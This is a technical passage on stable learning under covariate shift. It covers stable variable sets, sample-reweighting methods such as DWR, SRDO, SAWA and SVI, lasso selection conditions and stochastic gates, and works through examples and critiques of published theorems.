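The stable variables are often described as the causes of Y, which is true in one common model. Suppose Y = f(S) + noise, where f depends on every variable in S and the noise is independent of all the inputs. The mean of Y given X is then f(S) plus a constant, so S is the minimal stable variable set. Xu and colleagues point out that S is also the set of direct causes of Y. This holds however S is related to the other inputs.

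If the noise in Y is independent of all the inputs, none of the inputs can be an effect of Y, because an effect of Y would carry some of that noise. Without this assumption, the stable set can include variables that are not direct causes of Y, and it can omit some that are. In the example with two inputs, X2 is a direct cause of Y because it changes the spread of Y, but it is not in the minimal stable set.

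An effect of Y usually belongs to the stable set. Suppose that, in the running example, Y also includes noise with variance 1, and a new input C equals Y plus a measurement error with variance 1. Both errors are normally distributed and independent of everything else. The best prediction from all the inputs is then the average of C and (S1 + S2 + S1·S2). The minimal stable set is {S1, S2, C}, and including C lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5.

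This gain lasts as long as P(Y|X) stays fixed, which it does if only the frequencies of S1, S2 and V change. If the test environment instead uses a worse instrument, whose measurement error has variance 9, the old prediction has an error of 2.5, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the two causes. This is no longer covariate shift, because the relation between Y and the inputs has changed. Before keeping an effect of Y, the analyst should therefore ask whether the process that produces it will stay the same. If it might not, the definitions in a later section that use several training environments fit the problem better.

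An input can belong to the set without being a cause or an effect of the outcome. *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023) gives lung cancer as an example. Its Markov boundary contains two causes (smoking and genetics), two effects (coughing and fatigue) and allergy, which is another cause of coughing. A cough is weaker evidence of cancer in a patient with an allergy that explains it, so a model that uses coughing should also use allergy. Because lung cancer is a yes-or-no outcome, the minimal stable set is the same five variables, only two of which are direct causes.

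### Other losses and outcomes with several classes

The theory covers squared error and binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. For both, the best prediction is E[Y|X]. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the conditional median, and the stable set can then leave out a variable needed to predict the median.

For example, suppose that when an input is positive, Y is 3 with probability one quarter and −1 otherwise, and that when the input is negative, Y is −3 with probability one quarter and 1 otherwise. The mean of Y is zero in both cases, so the minimal stable set is empty. But the median is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Using the input to predict the median gives an average absolute error of 1, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero.

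With three or more unordered classes, such as cat, dog and horse, E[Y|X] has no meaning, and Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same definition with a single numerical outcome. An analyst could code each class as its own yes-or-no outcome, find the stable set for each, and keep every variable that appears in at least one set. With a strictly positive density, those variables would determine all the class probabilities, but the analyst would have to run the selection once per class, and errors from the runs would accumulate.

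### When several minimal sets exist

If the density is not strictly positive, there can be more than one minimal stable set. Suppose V equals S1·S2 in every training case. Any two of the three inputs then determine the third, so {S1, S2}, {S1, V} and {S2, V} are all minimal, and each predicts Y without error. In the reversed environment, {S1, S2} still has no error, but the other two pairs each have an error of 7.2. Even with unlimited training data, the analyst could not tell which pair to choose.

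The reversed environment contains combinations that never occurred in training, so it does not contradict the optimality theorem. All three pairs remain equally good as long as the support stays the same. Multiple minimal sets become dangerous when a shift breaks a relationship that held without exception in the training data.

Strict positivity is a stronger condition than uniqueness requires. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) studies the corresponding problem for conditional independence. In its counterexample, an input A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus an error of at most 0.3. The outcome is around 10 when B is positive and around 0 when it is negative. A and B always have the same sign, so either one is enough to predict the outcome.

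For continuous densities, Peters proves that this ambiguity cannot arise if the possible values form a single connected region, or if separate regions can be linked by lines parallel to the axes. Only one input changes along each line, and the prediction has to stay the same. A few impossible combinations of values are therefore often harmless, and the same argument works for conditional means.

Exact constraints among the inputs are more troublesome. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) considers inputs that add up to a constant, such as the shares of a budget. If there are four shares and the outcome depends on the sum of the first two, the last two carry the same information about the outcome, so both pairs are Markov boundaries. In theory, the two pairs are no longer equivalent if the coefficient of the second share changes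 from 1 to 0.999, but an analyst could hardly distinguish the two cases in a real sample.

Researchers disagree about how common such ties are. In genetics, studies of the same disease often find different gene sets that predict it about equally well. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* links this to multiple Markov boundaries, and proves that the boundaries are exactly the gene sets with maximal predictive power and no redundant members. Strobl and Visweswaran consider the evidence inconclusive, because small samples can produce the same pattern even when only one boundary exists. They regard strict positivity as a reasonable assumption whenever the data contain some uncertainty.

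*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that the boundary is unique if and only if the variables common to all boundaries themselves form a boundary. The three pairs above have no variable in common, and the empty set does not predict Y, so this test correctly shows that the boundary is not unique. The paper also proves that adding noise to every variable outside one boundary makes that boundary the only one. This does not solve the analyst's problem, because adding noise to V would single out {S1, S2}, while adding it to S2 would single out {S1, V}.

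### When a stable variable is missing from the data

The minimal stable variable set can include only inputs that the analyst has measured. Suppose nobody recorded S2. The best training prediction from the remaining inputs, S1 and V, is S1 + 0.8V + 0.8·S1·V. Both inputs are needed, so the minimal stable variable set is now {S1, V}. V counts as "stable" here because it carries information about S2.

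After the reversal, the best prediction from the same two inputs is S1 − 0.8V − 0.8·S1·V. P(Y|X) has changed, although the process that generates Y has not. Whether a shift counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which variables are in the data, because leaving one out can turn a pure covariate shift into a change in P(Y|X).

An analyst who follows the definition here keeps V, and the error rises from 0.72 to 5.84, while a model with S1 alone would have an error of 2 in both environments. The analyst cannot detect the problem from the training data alone, because {S1, V} meets the definition exactly. They would need to know what was left unmeasured or have data from a second environment where V's relation to the outcome differs.

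## Weighting the sample so that the variables become independent

In principle, an analyst could find the minimal stable variable set by fitting a flexible model to every subset of the inputs, but this is impractical because even 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Stable learning replaces this search with one linear regression on weighted training data. The weights make the inputs statistically independent of one another, so an unstable variable gets a coefficient of zero even if the true relation is not linear.

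The most common choice of independence weights, for d inputs, is

w(x) = P(x1)·P(x2)·…·P(xd) / P(x1, x2, …, xd)

Each training example's weight is a ratio. The numerator is the frequency its combination of inputs would have if the inputs were independent and each kept its own training distribution. The denominator is the combination's actual frequency in the training data. This is importance weighting towards an artificial target distribution, which the analyst can construct from the training inputs alone.

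### Why unstable variables get a coefficient of zero

Xu and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 5.1. Let E_w denote an average over the weighted data, and suppose that the weighted inputs are independent with mean zero and that the regression has no constant.

1. The weighted least-squares coefficients are Σ_w⁻¹·E_w[X·Y], where Σ_w is the matrix of the weighted average products E_w[Xi·Xj].
2. For two different inputs, independence gives E_w[Xi·Xj] = E_w[Xi]·E_w[Xj] = 0. The matrix is therefore diagonal, and the coefficient of an unstable variable V is simply E_w[V·Y]/E_w[V²].
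3. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they do not change P(Y|X). Since V is unstable, E[Y|X] is still some function f(S) of the stable variables.
4. V is independent of S in the weighted data, so E_w[V·Y] = E_w[V·f(S)] = E_w[V]·E_w[f(S)] = E_w[V]·E_w[Y].
5. E_w[V] is zero, and so is the coefficient.

None of these steps requires f to be linear. The regression can be as misspecified as before, but V no longer substitutes for the terms the regression lacks. The theorem also assumes a strictly positive density and finite weighted averages of the squared inputs and the squared outcome.

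The zero-mean condition is needed because the regression has no constant. If Y is always 1 and V is 0 or 1 equally often, regressing Y on V without a constant gives V a coefficient of 1, even though Y does not depend on V. With a constant, the numerator of the coefficient becomes the weighted covariance E_w[V·Y] − E_w[V]·E_w[Y], which step 4 shows is zero whatever the mean of V.

In the running example, each of the eight combinations of signs would have probability 0.125 if the inputs were independent. The four combinations in which V agrees with S1·S2 have probability 0.225 each, so their weight is 0.125/0.225, or about 0.556. The other four have probability 0.025 each, so their weight is 5. In the weighted data, V agrees with the product half the time, so its coefficient falls from 0.8 to zero, while S1 and S2 keep their coefficients of 1.

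These weights are proportional to the halfway weights (λ = 0.5) from the earlier comparison of partial corrections, so the effective sample size is again 36% of the sample. The analyst can compute them from the training inputs alone, whereas the earlier method required inputs from the reversed environment.

### Learning the weights by removing correlations

The joint density in the denominator is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Kuang and colleagues avoid estimating it in the method they proposed in 2020, Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR). They give each training case i its own weight W_i and choose the weights to minimize the sum of the squared weighted covariances over all pairs of inputs:

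L(W) = Σ_{j≠k} [ (1/n)·Σ_i W_i·x_ij·x_ik − (1/n)·Σ_i W_i·x_ij · (1/n)·Σ_i W_i·x_ik ]²

Many sets of weights can bring this loss to zero, because ten inputs have only 45 covariances and there may be thousands of weights. Kuang and colleagues therefore penalize the average squared weight to keep the effective sample size from falling too low. They also penalize the average weight for differing from 1, which prevents setting every weight to zero. They prove that the solution is unique for suitable penalties.

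The full algorithm learns the weights and the coefficients together:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every case and a coefficient of 0 for every input.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed and improve the weights by gradient descent.
3. Hold the weights fixed and improve the coefficients of a weighted lasso.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of cases times the square of the number of inputs. Xu and colleagues use a simpler version that first learns the weights without using the outcome, then fits the regression.

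DWR fails on the running example because zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. No two of the three inputs correlate in the training data, so the loss is already zero when every weight is 1, and the penalty on squared weights favors equal weights. DWR therefore leaves the data unweighted, and V keeps its coefficient of 0.8.

Learning the weights and the model together can make matters worse, because the weights are then also chosen to reduce the weighted prediction error. The easiest way to reduce it is to ignore the cases in which V differs from the product. If those cases get a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 10/9, every covariance is still zero, and coefficients of 1, 1 and 1 fit the remaining cases perfectly. The average squared weight is only 1.11, so a limit on it would have to be very strict to rule this solution out. After the reversal, the model has an error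 of 3.6, compared with 2.92 for ordinary least squares.

Kuang and colleagues are aware that covariances are only an approximation. They start from a criterion that compares all powers of each pair of inputs, and they suggest adding polynomial functions of the inputs where higher moments matter. Powers of single inputs would not help here, because every power of a sign is either the sign itself or 1, and each pair of inputs is already fully independent. Adding the product S1·S2 as a column would help, because its covariance with V is 0.8. But an analyst who thinks of that column can include it in the regression, and V then gets a coefficient of zero even without reweighting.

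The method depends on the weights also reducing the correlation between V and the omitted nonlinear part of f(S). Kuang and colleagues support this with experiments but do not prove it. In their simulated data, the biased selection of cases linked V to the whole of f(S), including its linear part, so removing the linear correlation probably weakened the rest of the link too. This cannot happen when the link consists entirely of a three-way pattern.

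### Learning the weights by shuffling the columns

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, estimate the density ratio directly with a method they call the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO):

1. Create an artificial dataset. For each new row, draw the value of every input separately and at random from that input's column in the real data.
2. Label the artificial rows 1 and the real rows 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
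3. Give each real row the weight p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the row is artificial.
4. Divide the weights by their average, so that their mean is 1.

Drawing the columns separately breaks every dependence among the inputs, including those among three or more. In the running example, V agrees with S1·S2 in half of the artificial rows and 90% of the real ones. With equal numbers of artificial and real rows, a row in which they agree has p = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.357 and a weight of 0.556. A row in which they disagree has p = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.833 and a weight of 5.

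As with importance weighting, the classifier has to be flexible enough to detect the three-way pattern, which a logistic regression on S1, S2 and V would miss. Xu and colleagues use a small neural network with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and they limit the weights to between 1/γ and γ, with γ set to 5, 10 or 20. SRDO thus needs a flexible model for the classifier rather than for predicting Y. This can be an advantage because the classifier does not use outcomes, so the analyst can also train it on cases from the training environment without a recorded Y. The analyst can also create as many artificial rows as they like.

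For a yes-or-no outcome, Shen and colleagues divide the density ratio by q(1 − q), where q is a case's predicted probability of a "yes". They do this because logistic regression is approximately a least-squares problem that already weights each case in proportion to q(1 − q), and the division cancels that factor. Cases with q close to 0 or 1 would then get very large weights, so they suggest leaving those cases out.

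Shen and colleagues developed SRDO to deal with collinearity, or strong linear correlation among the inputs. They show that if the best linear description of the outcome is wrong by at most δ at any point, the coefficients can be wrong by as much as δ/γ, even with unlimited data. Here γ² now stands for the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. For two standardized inputs with a correlation of 0.99, that eigenvalue is 0.01, so a small misspecification can cause an error ten times as large in the coefficients. Weighting raises γ towards 1 but increases the error from noise in the outcome. That error is proportional to σ·√(E[w²]/n)/γ, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and n/E[w²] is the effective sample size, because the average weight is 1.

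Weighting therefore helps only when the reduction in bias exceeds the extra noise. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, SRDO's coefficients were less accurate than those from ordinary least squares when the sample had 500 cases, but more accurate when it had 2,000.

Collinearity does not explain V's coefficient of 0.8 in the running example, because the covariance matrix of the inputs is the identity matrix and γ is already 1. SRDO corrects the coefficient because its weights remove all dependence among the inputs, which is more than the argument about collinearity requires.

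### How close a real sample comes

With finite data and estimated weights, V's coefficient is rarely exactly zero. Theorem 5.3 of Xu and colleagues bounds the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and those that ideal weights and unlimited data would give. The bound is the sum of three parts, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n.

| Source of error | What increases it | What reduces it |
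|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome | The noise variance, the number of inputs and the upper limit on the weights | More cases |
| Misspecification of the linear model | The square of the model's largest error, the square of the largest input vector's length and the upper limit on the weights | More cases |
| Errors in the weights | ε², the mean squared difference between the estimated and the ideal weights | More accurate weights |

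More cases reduce the last part only if they make the weights more accurate. The analyst can target that part directly by replacing the classifier's usual loss with the least-squares loss E_train[w²]/2 − E_shuffled[w]. The loss for any set of weights exceeds the minimum by exactly ε²/2.

Each part of the bound is also divided by Λ − ε·√E[‖X‖⁴] or its square, where Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_w and ‖X‖ is the length of the input vector. The theorem applies only if this difference is positive. In the running example, Λ is 1 and ‖X‖⁴ is always 9, so ε must be below 1/3. The equal weights that DWR returns have an ε of about 1.33, so the theorem does not apply to them. Xu and colleagues remark that this condition is harder to meet with DWR than with SRDO. In their experiments, SRDO usually did better, particularly when the outcome was a complicated nonlinear function.

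The bound is too loose for planning a sample size. In the example, with ideal weights, no noise and the remainder ignored, the bound holds with 95% probability from about 470 cases upwards, but guaranteeing that the coefficients are off by less than 0.8 takes about 8,500 cases. The actual sampling error is much smaller. With 1,000 cases and ideal weights, V's coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around zero.

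### Stable variables that also get a coefficient of zero

Stable variables can disappear along with the unstable ones. Suppose the outcome is Y = S1·S2, without the linear terms. The minimal stable variable set is still {S1, S2}. Under the independence weights, however, the coefficient of S1 is E_w[S1·Y] = E_w[S1²·S2] = E_w[S2] = 0, and the coefficient of S2 is zero for the same reason. V's coefficient is zero as well, so an analyst who keeps the variables with nonzero coefficients would keep nothing. (Ordinary least squares would be worse, since it gives V a coefficient of 0.8 and the other two zero, and so selects exactly the wrong variable.)

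This conflicts with Theorem 5.2 of Xu and colleagues. It holds that for every stable variable there are some independence weights under which its coefficient is not zero. By their definition, independence weights must also give every input a mean of zero. Under any such weights,

E_w[S1·Y] = E_w[S1²·S2] = E_w[S1²]·E_w[S2] = 0

The calculation is the same for signs and continuous inputs, so the theorem as stated is false for a pure product, even if the variables are required to be continuous.

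The proof uses a distribution for the other inputs under which the average outcome varies with S1, without showing that their means are zero, as the proof requires. If we drop the zero-mean condition and add a constant to the regression, the construction works, and two-valued inputs are enough. For example, suppose the weights keep the three inputs independent and make each one positive in 75% of cases. Each input then has a mean of 0.5, and the average outcome given S1 is 0.5·S1. The coefficients of S1 and S2 are both 0.5, and V's is still zero. The effective sample size falls slightly, from 36% to 31% of the sample.

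Xu and colleagues mention that their method can miss a stable variable that affects Y but has no linear correlation with it in the weighted data. They call such cases very rare, which is reasonable if the correlation can be zero only by coincidence, but symmetry can also make it zero. SRDO keeps each input's training distribution, so it misses inputs that each have mean zero and affect Y only through their product. It also misses S1 when Y = S1² and S1 is distributed symmetrically around zero, although in that case weights that skew S1 while keeping its mean at zero would reveal it.

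An analyst who suspects relations of this kind could repeat the regression under several skewed target distributions and keep each variable that has a clearly nonzero coefficient in at least one run. If each regression includes a constant, the argument of Theorem 5.1 excludes V in every run in theory. In a finite sample, each extra run raises the chance of keeping V because of noise.

### The cost of correlated stable variables

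The independence weights reduce the effective sample size in the running example by almost two thirds, and the loss is much larger when the stable variables are correlated. Suppose S1 and S2 agree in 95% of cases instead of half, while V still equals their product with probability 0.9. The weights that make all three inputs independent with mean zero then range from about 0.29 to 50, and the effective sample size is 6.8% of the actual sample size.

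A 2022 paper by Yu and colleagues identified this weakness in DWR and SRDO and concluded that both need an enormous sample to work. The losses multiply as the number of correlated inputs grows. With five separate pairs of signs, each agreeing 95% of the time, a million cases would give an effective sample of about 250. For two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.4, the density-ratio weights leave an effective sample 71% of the original size. At a correlation of 0.5 or more, the average squared weight is infinite, so SRDO can work only with some limit on the weights.

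Much of this loss is unnecessary. The proof of Theorem 5.1 uses the fact that V is independent of the stable variables, but V's coefficient does not depend on whether S1 and S2 are independent of each other. If V has mean zero and is independent of the pair (S1, S2), the matrix Σ_w splits into blocks for the stable and unstable variables, and V's coefficient is zero however strongly S1 and S2 correlate. In the example with 95% agreement, weights of 0.556 and 5 make V independent of the pair and keep 36% of the sample.

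The analyst does not know in advance which variables are stable, but may be able to find groups of inputs that belong together. *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) adapts DWR to remove correlations between groups but not within them. Forming the groups requires environment labels, as Yu and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, so the method cannot be used on a single dataset without them. If a stable and an unstable variable are placed in the same group, the weights also leave the correlation between them in place. Yu and colleagues' 2022 method, explained in the next section, needs no environment labels and uses the selected variables to guide the weights.

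### Averaging several sets of weights

Yu and colleagues' 2025 method, Sample Weight Averaging (SAWA), reduces the variance of the weights without using environment labels or outcomes. The analyst runs DWR, SRDO or a similar method several times on the same data, each time from a different random starting point, then averages each case's weights across the runs. The runs don't depend on one another, so they can be done in parallel. Yu and colleagues use ten runs because they found that more brought almost no further improvement.

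For DWR, Yu and colleagues prove that the average of several valid sets of weights is also valid if the weights must make both the covariances and the means of the inputs exactly zero. When the means are zero, each covariance is a weighted sum of products, Σ_i W_i·x_ij·x_ik. All the conditions are then linear in the weights, so the average of two sets of weights that satisfy them also satisfies them. With p inputs, there are p(p − 1)/2 conditions on the covariances, p on the means and one on the total weight. This makes p(p + 1)/2 + 1 conditions in total, or 56 for ten inputs. If there are more cases than conditions, there are either infinitely many solutions or none.

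The argument fails without the condition on the means, because the covariance then includes a product of two weighted means and is no longer linear in the weights. The proof for SRDO covers the least-squares loss with weighting functions that are linear in their parameters. Yu and colleagues extend it to neural networks only through an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

The expected squared error of the averaged weights is the sum of the squared bias of a single run, 1/K of its variance, and (K − 1)/K of the covariance between runs, where K is the number of runs. With ten runs, averaging leaves a tenth of the variance but nine tenths of the covariance. All the runs use the same training cases, so they share any error that comes from the sample itself. The method therefore works best when different starting points lead to very different weights. But DWR includes a penalty that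 makes the solution unique, and if every run reached that solution, averaging would change nothing.

Averaging the weights across runs gives a mean squared weight no larger than the average over the individual runs, so it tends to raise the effective sample size. It cannot avoid the reduction that independence requires. In the running example, independence with mean zero requires average weights of 0.556 and 5 for the two kinds of cases. Averaging can even out the weights of cases with identical inputs, but the effective sample size is still at most 36% of the actual sample size.

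### Learned features

All of this assumes that the inputs are meaningful variables, which the pixels in a photograph are not. In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) instead apply independence weights to the features that a neural network learns from images, without using environment labels. Their method, StableNet, extends DWR with random Fourier features, which are cosine waves of each feature with randomly drawn frequencies and shifts. Removing the correlations between these waves also removes nonlinear dependence between two features, though it can still miss a pattern that appears only among three. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) applies the approach to recommender systems and describes a version for graph neural networks, StableGNN. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*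 (2025) uses sample weighting to measure the importance of features. The theorems above concern linear regression on fixed inputs, so they do not apply directly to these networks, whose features change during training. The effect of weights on a large network can also fade during training, as Byrd and Lipton found for class weights.

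## Selecting a sparse set under the weights

In a real sample, the learned weights never make the inputs exactly independent, so unstable variables keep small coefficients. Yu and colleagues found that DWR always gave the unstable variables coefficients that clearly differed from zero, especially in small samples. An analyst who keeps every variable with a nonzero coefficient would discard nothing. Their 2022 method, Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), therefore adds a sparsity penalty to the weighted fit, so that each variable in the model increases the penalty.

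### How a penalty removes leftover coefficients

The lasso has the simplest penalty of this kind. The analyst chooses the coefficients b that minimize

½·E_w[(Y − b·X)²] + λ·Σ_j |b_j|

Here λ is the size of the penalty, whereas in the earlier comparison of partial weights it was an exponent. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, as in the running example, each least-squares coefficient moves towards zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero.

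The table compares the unweighted data with data under imperfect weights, which leave a correlation of 0.1 between V and S1·S2.

| Data | Least-squares coefficients of S1, S2, V | λ needed to remove V | Coefficients at that λ | λ that selects exactly S1 and S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.8 up to 1 |
| Imperfect weights | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 up to 1 |

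The shrinkage of S1 and S2 is harmless if the analyst refits the model afterwards. The last column matters more, because without weights only a narrow range of penalties removes V and keeps S1 and S2. If the coefficient of S2 in the formula for Y were 0.5 instead of 1, no penalty would work on the unweighted data, because S2 would drop out before V as the penalty grew. With the imperfect weights, any λ from 0.1 up to 0.5 would still select S1 and S2.

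Imperfect weights also keep a larger effective sample size. To leave a correlation of 0.1, they only need to reduce the agreement between V and the product to 55%, which gives an effective sample size of 42%, compared with 36% under full independence.

The analyst could also fit the weighted regression without a penalty and drop all coefficients below some cut-off. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and B. Yu, 2006) discusses this option for linear models. In its simulations, the lasso selected variables no better than a cut-off in large samples but seemed to have an advantage in small ones.

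### When the lasso selects the right variables

A penalty can also select an unstable variable that ordinary least squares would leave out. In an example by Zhao and Yu, the outcome is 2·X1 + 3·X2 plus noise, where X1 and X2 are uncorrelated and each have variance one. A third input is X3 = ⅔·X1 + ⅔·X2 + ⅓·e, where e is independent noise. The linear model is correct, so with unlimited data least squares gives X3 a coefficient of zero.

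The lasso keeps X3 in the model however small the penalty, because one unit of X3 replaces two thirds of a unit each of X1 and X2. This removes 4/3 from the penalty and adds only 1. For small λ, the coefficients of X1, X2 and X3 are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ. If the true coefficient of X1 is −2 instead of 2, X3 can't replace both inputs at once, and the lasso drops it.

The general rule, which Zhao and Yu call the irrepresentable condition, is

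|Cov(V, S)·Cov(S)⁻¹·sign(β_S)| ≤ 1 − η

for some positive η, where β_S holds the true coefficients of the relevant variables S. To check it, one regresses the irrelevant variable V on S, multiplies each coefficient by the sign of the matching entry in β_S, and adds them up. The sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1. In the example it is 4/3 with the coefficients 2 and 3, and zero with −2 and 3. Zhao and Yu prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the condition is sufficient and almost necessary for the lasso to select the right variables as the sample grows.

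The condition is harder to meet when many variables are relevant. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and found that it held for 34% of them when 4 of 8 inputs were relevant, but for only 1.3% when 16 of 32 were. They also show that it holds if all correlations between inputs stay below 1/(2q − 1) by some fixed margin, where q is the number of relevant variables. For five relevant variables, this limit is 0.11.

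A similar problem appears in random forests, which average many decision trees. In a simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise, and three irrelevant inputs have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and with X1 and X2. The forest gives X1 and X2 the highest importance scores when their correlation with each other is also 0.8, but it scores the irrelevant inputs higher when that correlation is 0.5. The sum in the lasso condition is 0.89 in the first case and 1.07 in the second, so the lasso would fail in the same case as the forest.

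Weights can therefore help without removing every correlation. In the example with X3, reducing its correlations with X1 and X2 from 0.67 to just under 0.5 would be enough.

### What SVI's theorem needs from the weights

Yu and colleagues extend Zhao and Yu's result to misspecified models in their Theorem 3.1. They write the outcome as

Y = S·β_S + g(S) + ε

where g(S) is a bounded nonlinear term, uncorrelated with the linear part, and ε is noise. If the covariance condition above holds in the sample, the theorem claims that the probability of selecting exactly the stable variables approaches 1 exponentially fast. The penalty must shrink to zero as the sample grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. Yu and colleagues conclude that weights only have to weaken the correlations between stable and unstable variables, even if the outcome is nonlinear.

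The running example contradicts this. Its nonlinear term is g(S) = S1·S2, which is bounded and uncorrelated with S1 and S2. V is uncorrelated with both stable variables, so the sum in the condition is zero even without weights. By the theorem, the lasso should therefore drop V. But V's coefficient is 0.8 − λ, so the lasso keeps V whenever the penalty λ is below 0.8, and more data make this more certain.

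The error is in how the proof treats V. Yu and colleagues show that the average of S·(g(S) + ε) is zero, because g(S) is uncorrelated with S. They then treat the corresponding term for V the same way, which is valid only if V is also uncorrelated with g(S). In the example, the covariance between V and g(S) is 0.8.

One could add this as an assumption, but we would then learn little about misspecification from the theorem. If g(S) is uncorrelated with every input, ordinary least squares already gives V a coefficient of zero with unlimited data, and the nonlinear term acts only as extra noise.

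A more useful repair is to allow a covariance r = E_w[V·g(S)] in the weighted data and ask how large it can be. With only the stable variables in the model, their lasso coefficients are β_S − λ·Cov(S)⁻¹·sign(β_S). V then stays out if

|r + λ·Cov(V, S)·Cov(S)⁻¹·sign(β_S)| ≤ λ

Under the covariance condition, the second term inside the bars is at most λ·(1 − η), so V stays out of the selected set whenever λ ≥ |r|/η. λ must also be small enough to keep every stable variable. In the example η is 1, so λ must be at least 0.8 without weights and at least 0.1 with the imperfect weights, as the table shows.

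The weights must therefore weaken V's correlations with the stable variables until the lasso condition holds, and make V's covariance with the omitted nonlinear term small compared with the stable variables' coefficients. Full independence achieves both. Removing pairwise covariances, as DWR does, guarantees only the first, and in the running example DWR leaves r at 0.8.

### Counting variables with stochastic gates

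Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's failure to shrinkage. Because the penalty makes the relevant coefficients too small, the lasso includes correlated irrelevant variables to compensate. They suggest a penalty closer to a count of the selected variables, which doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients.

Suppose we minimize the mean squared error plus a penalty of λ for each variable in the model. In the running example, dropping V raises the error by 0.64 without weights and by 0.01 with the imperfect weights, while dropping S1 or S2 raises it by 1. The correct pair, S1 and S2, is therefore selected for any λ between 0.64 and 1 without weights and for any λ between 0.01 and 1 with them, and their coefficients stay at 1.

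A count changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Yu and colleagues use a smooth substitute from Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*. Each input is multiplied by a random gate

m_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + ε_d))

where ε_d is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A gate of 0 removes the input and a gate of 1 passes it on unchanged. The probability that the gate is above zero is Φ(μ_d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of inputs in use, and it changes smoothly with μ.

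Yamada and colleagues start every μ at 0.5 and set σ to 0.5, so each gate is initially above zero 84% of the time. This σ maximizes the penalty's initial slope, which is 0.48·λ, compared with 0.19·λ at σ = 2 and almost nothing at σ = 0.1. During training, a larger coefficient can make up for a half-open gate, but it also magnifies the gate's noise. The loss is therefore lowest when the gates are fully open for useful inputs and closed for useless ones.

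The noise also lets training reverse early mistakes. Without it, an input whose gate closes early no longer affects the loss, so gradient descent cannot reopen the gate. In one of Yamada and colleagues' runs with 60 cases, the gate of a relevant input closed and then reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data.

Gates work with neural networks as well as linear models, so they can help select stable variables that have no linear effect. Yamada and colleagues tested them on data where the outcome was the exclusive-or of two binary inputs and the other inputs were irrelevant. The gates ranked the two relevant inputs first. Coded as signs, this outcome is the product S1·S2, for which the weighted linear regression in the previous section found no stable variables.

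Weights can still matter with a flexible model. Suppose Y = S1·S2, and V equals the product in 90% of cases. Without weights, V alone has an error of 0.36, while S1 and S2 together have no error but add one more λ to the penalty. V alone therefore has the lowest penalized error for λ between 0.36 and 0.64. Under independence weights, V is useless, and S1 and S2 together have the lowest penalized error for any λ below 0.5.

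### The SVI algorithm

SVI combines the weights and the gates in a single loss:

L(θ, μ) = E[ w(X)·( E_m[loss(f(m⊙X; θ), Y)] + λ·Σ_d Φ(μ_d/σ) ) ]

Here f is the predictive model with parameters θ, and m⊙X is the input vector multiplied elementwise by the gates. Yu and colleagues interpret each gate mean μ_d as the probability that input d is stable. This interpretation is loose, because μ_d is not a fitted probability and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

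The probabilities then serve to improve the weights. Removing correlations among stable variables wastes data, as the previous section showed, so SVI multiplies each covariance in DWR's loss by

A_ij = 1 − μ_i·μ_j

before squaring it. For two inputs with gate means of 0.95, A is about 0.1, and their squared covariance counts for only 1% of its usual amount. For one input at 0.95 and another at 0.05, it still counts for 91%.

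The full procedure is:

1. Set every A_ij to 1.
2. Learn the sample weights by minimizing the masked covariances.
3. Hold the weights fixed, and learn θ and μ by minimizing L.
4. Average μ over the last few rounds, and compute a new A from this average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Select the inputs whose latest μ is at or above a threshold.

The moving average affects only the mask, so one unusual final round can still change the selection. An analyst can check for this by also applying the threshold to the average and comparing the two sets. The analyst should also clip the gate means to between 0 and 1 before computing A. Two means of 1.5 would give A = −1.25, and after squaring, the loss would penalize the correlation between those two variables more heavily than at the start.

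The mask can preserve much of the effective sample size. In the earlier variant, where S1 and S2 agree in 95% of cases, removing their correlation while keeping both signs balanced cuts the effective sample size to 19%. If both gates are fully open, A is zero and the weights don't have to remove that correlation.

The feedback can also preserve a mistake. If V has a gate mean of 0.9 after the first round and S1 has 0.95, their squared covariance counts for only 2% in the next round. The weights then leave most of the correlation in place, and V is more likely to stay in the model. Averaging over rounds slows this effect but does not rule it out.

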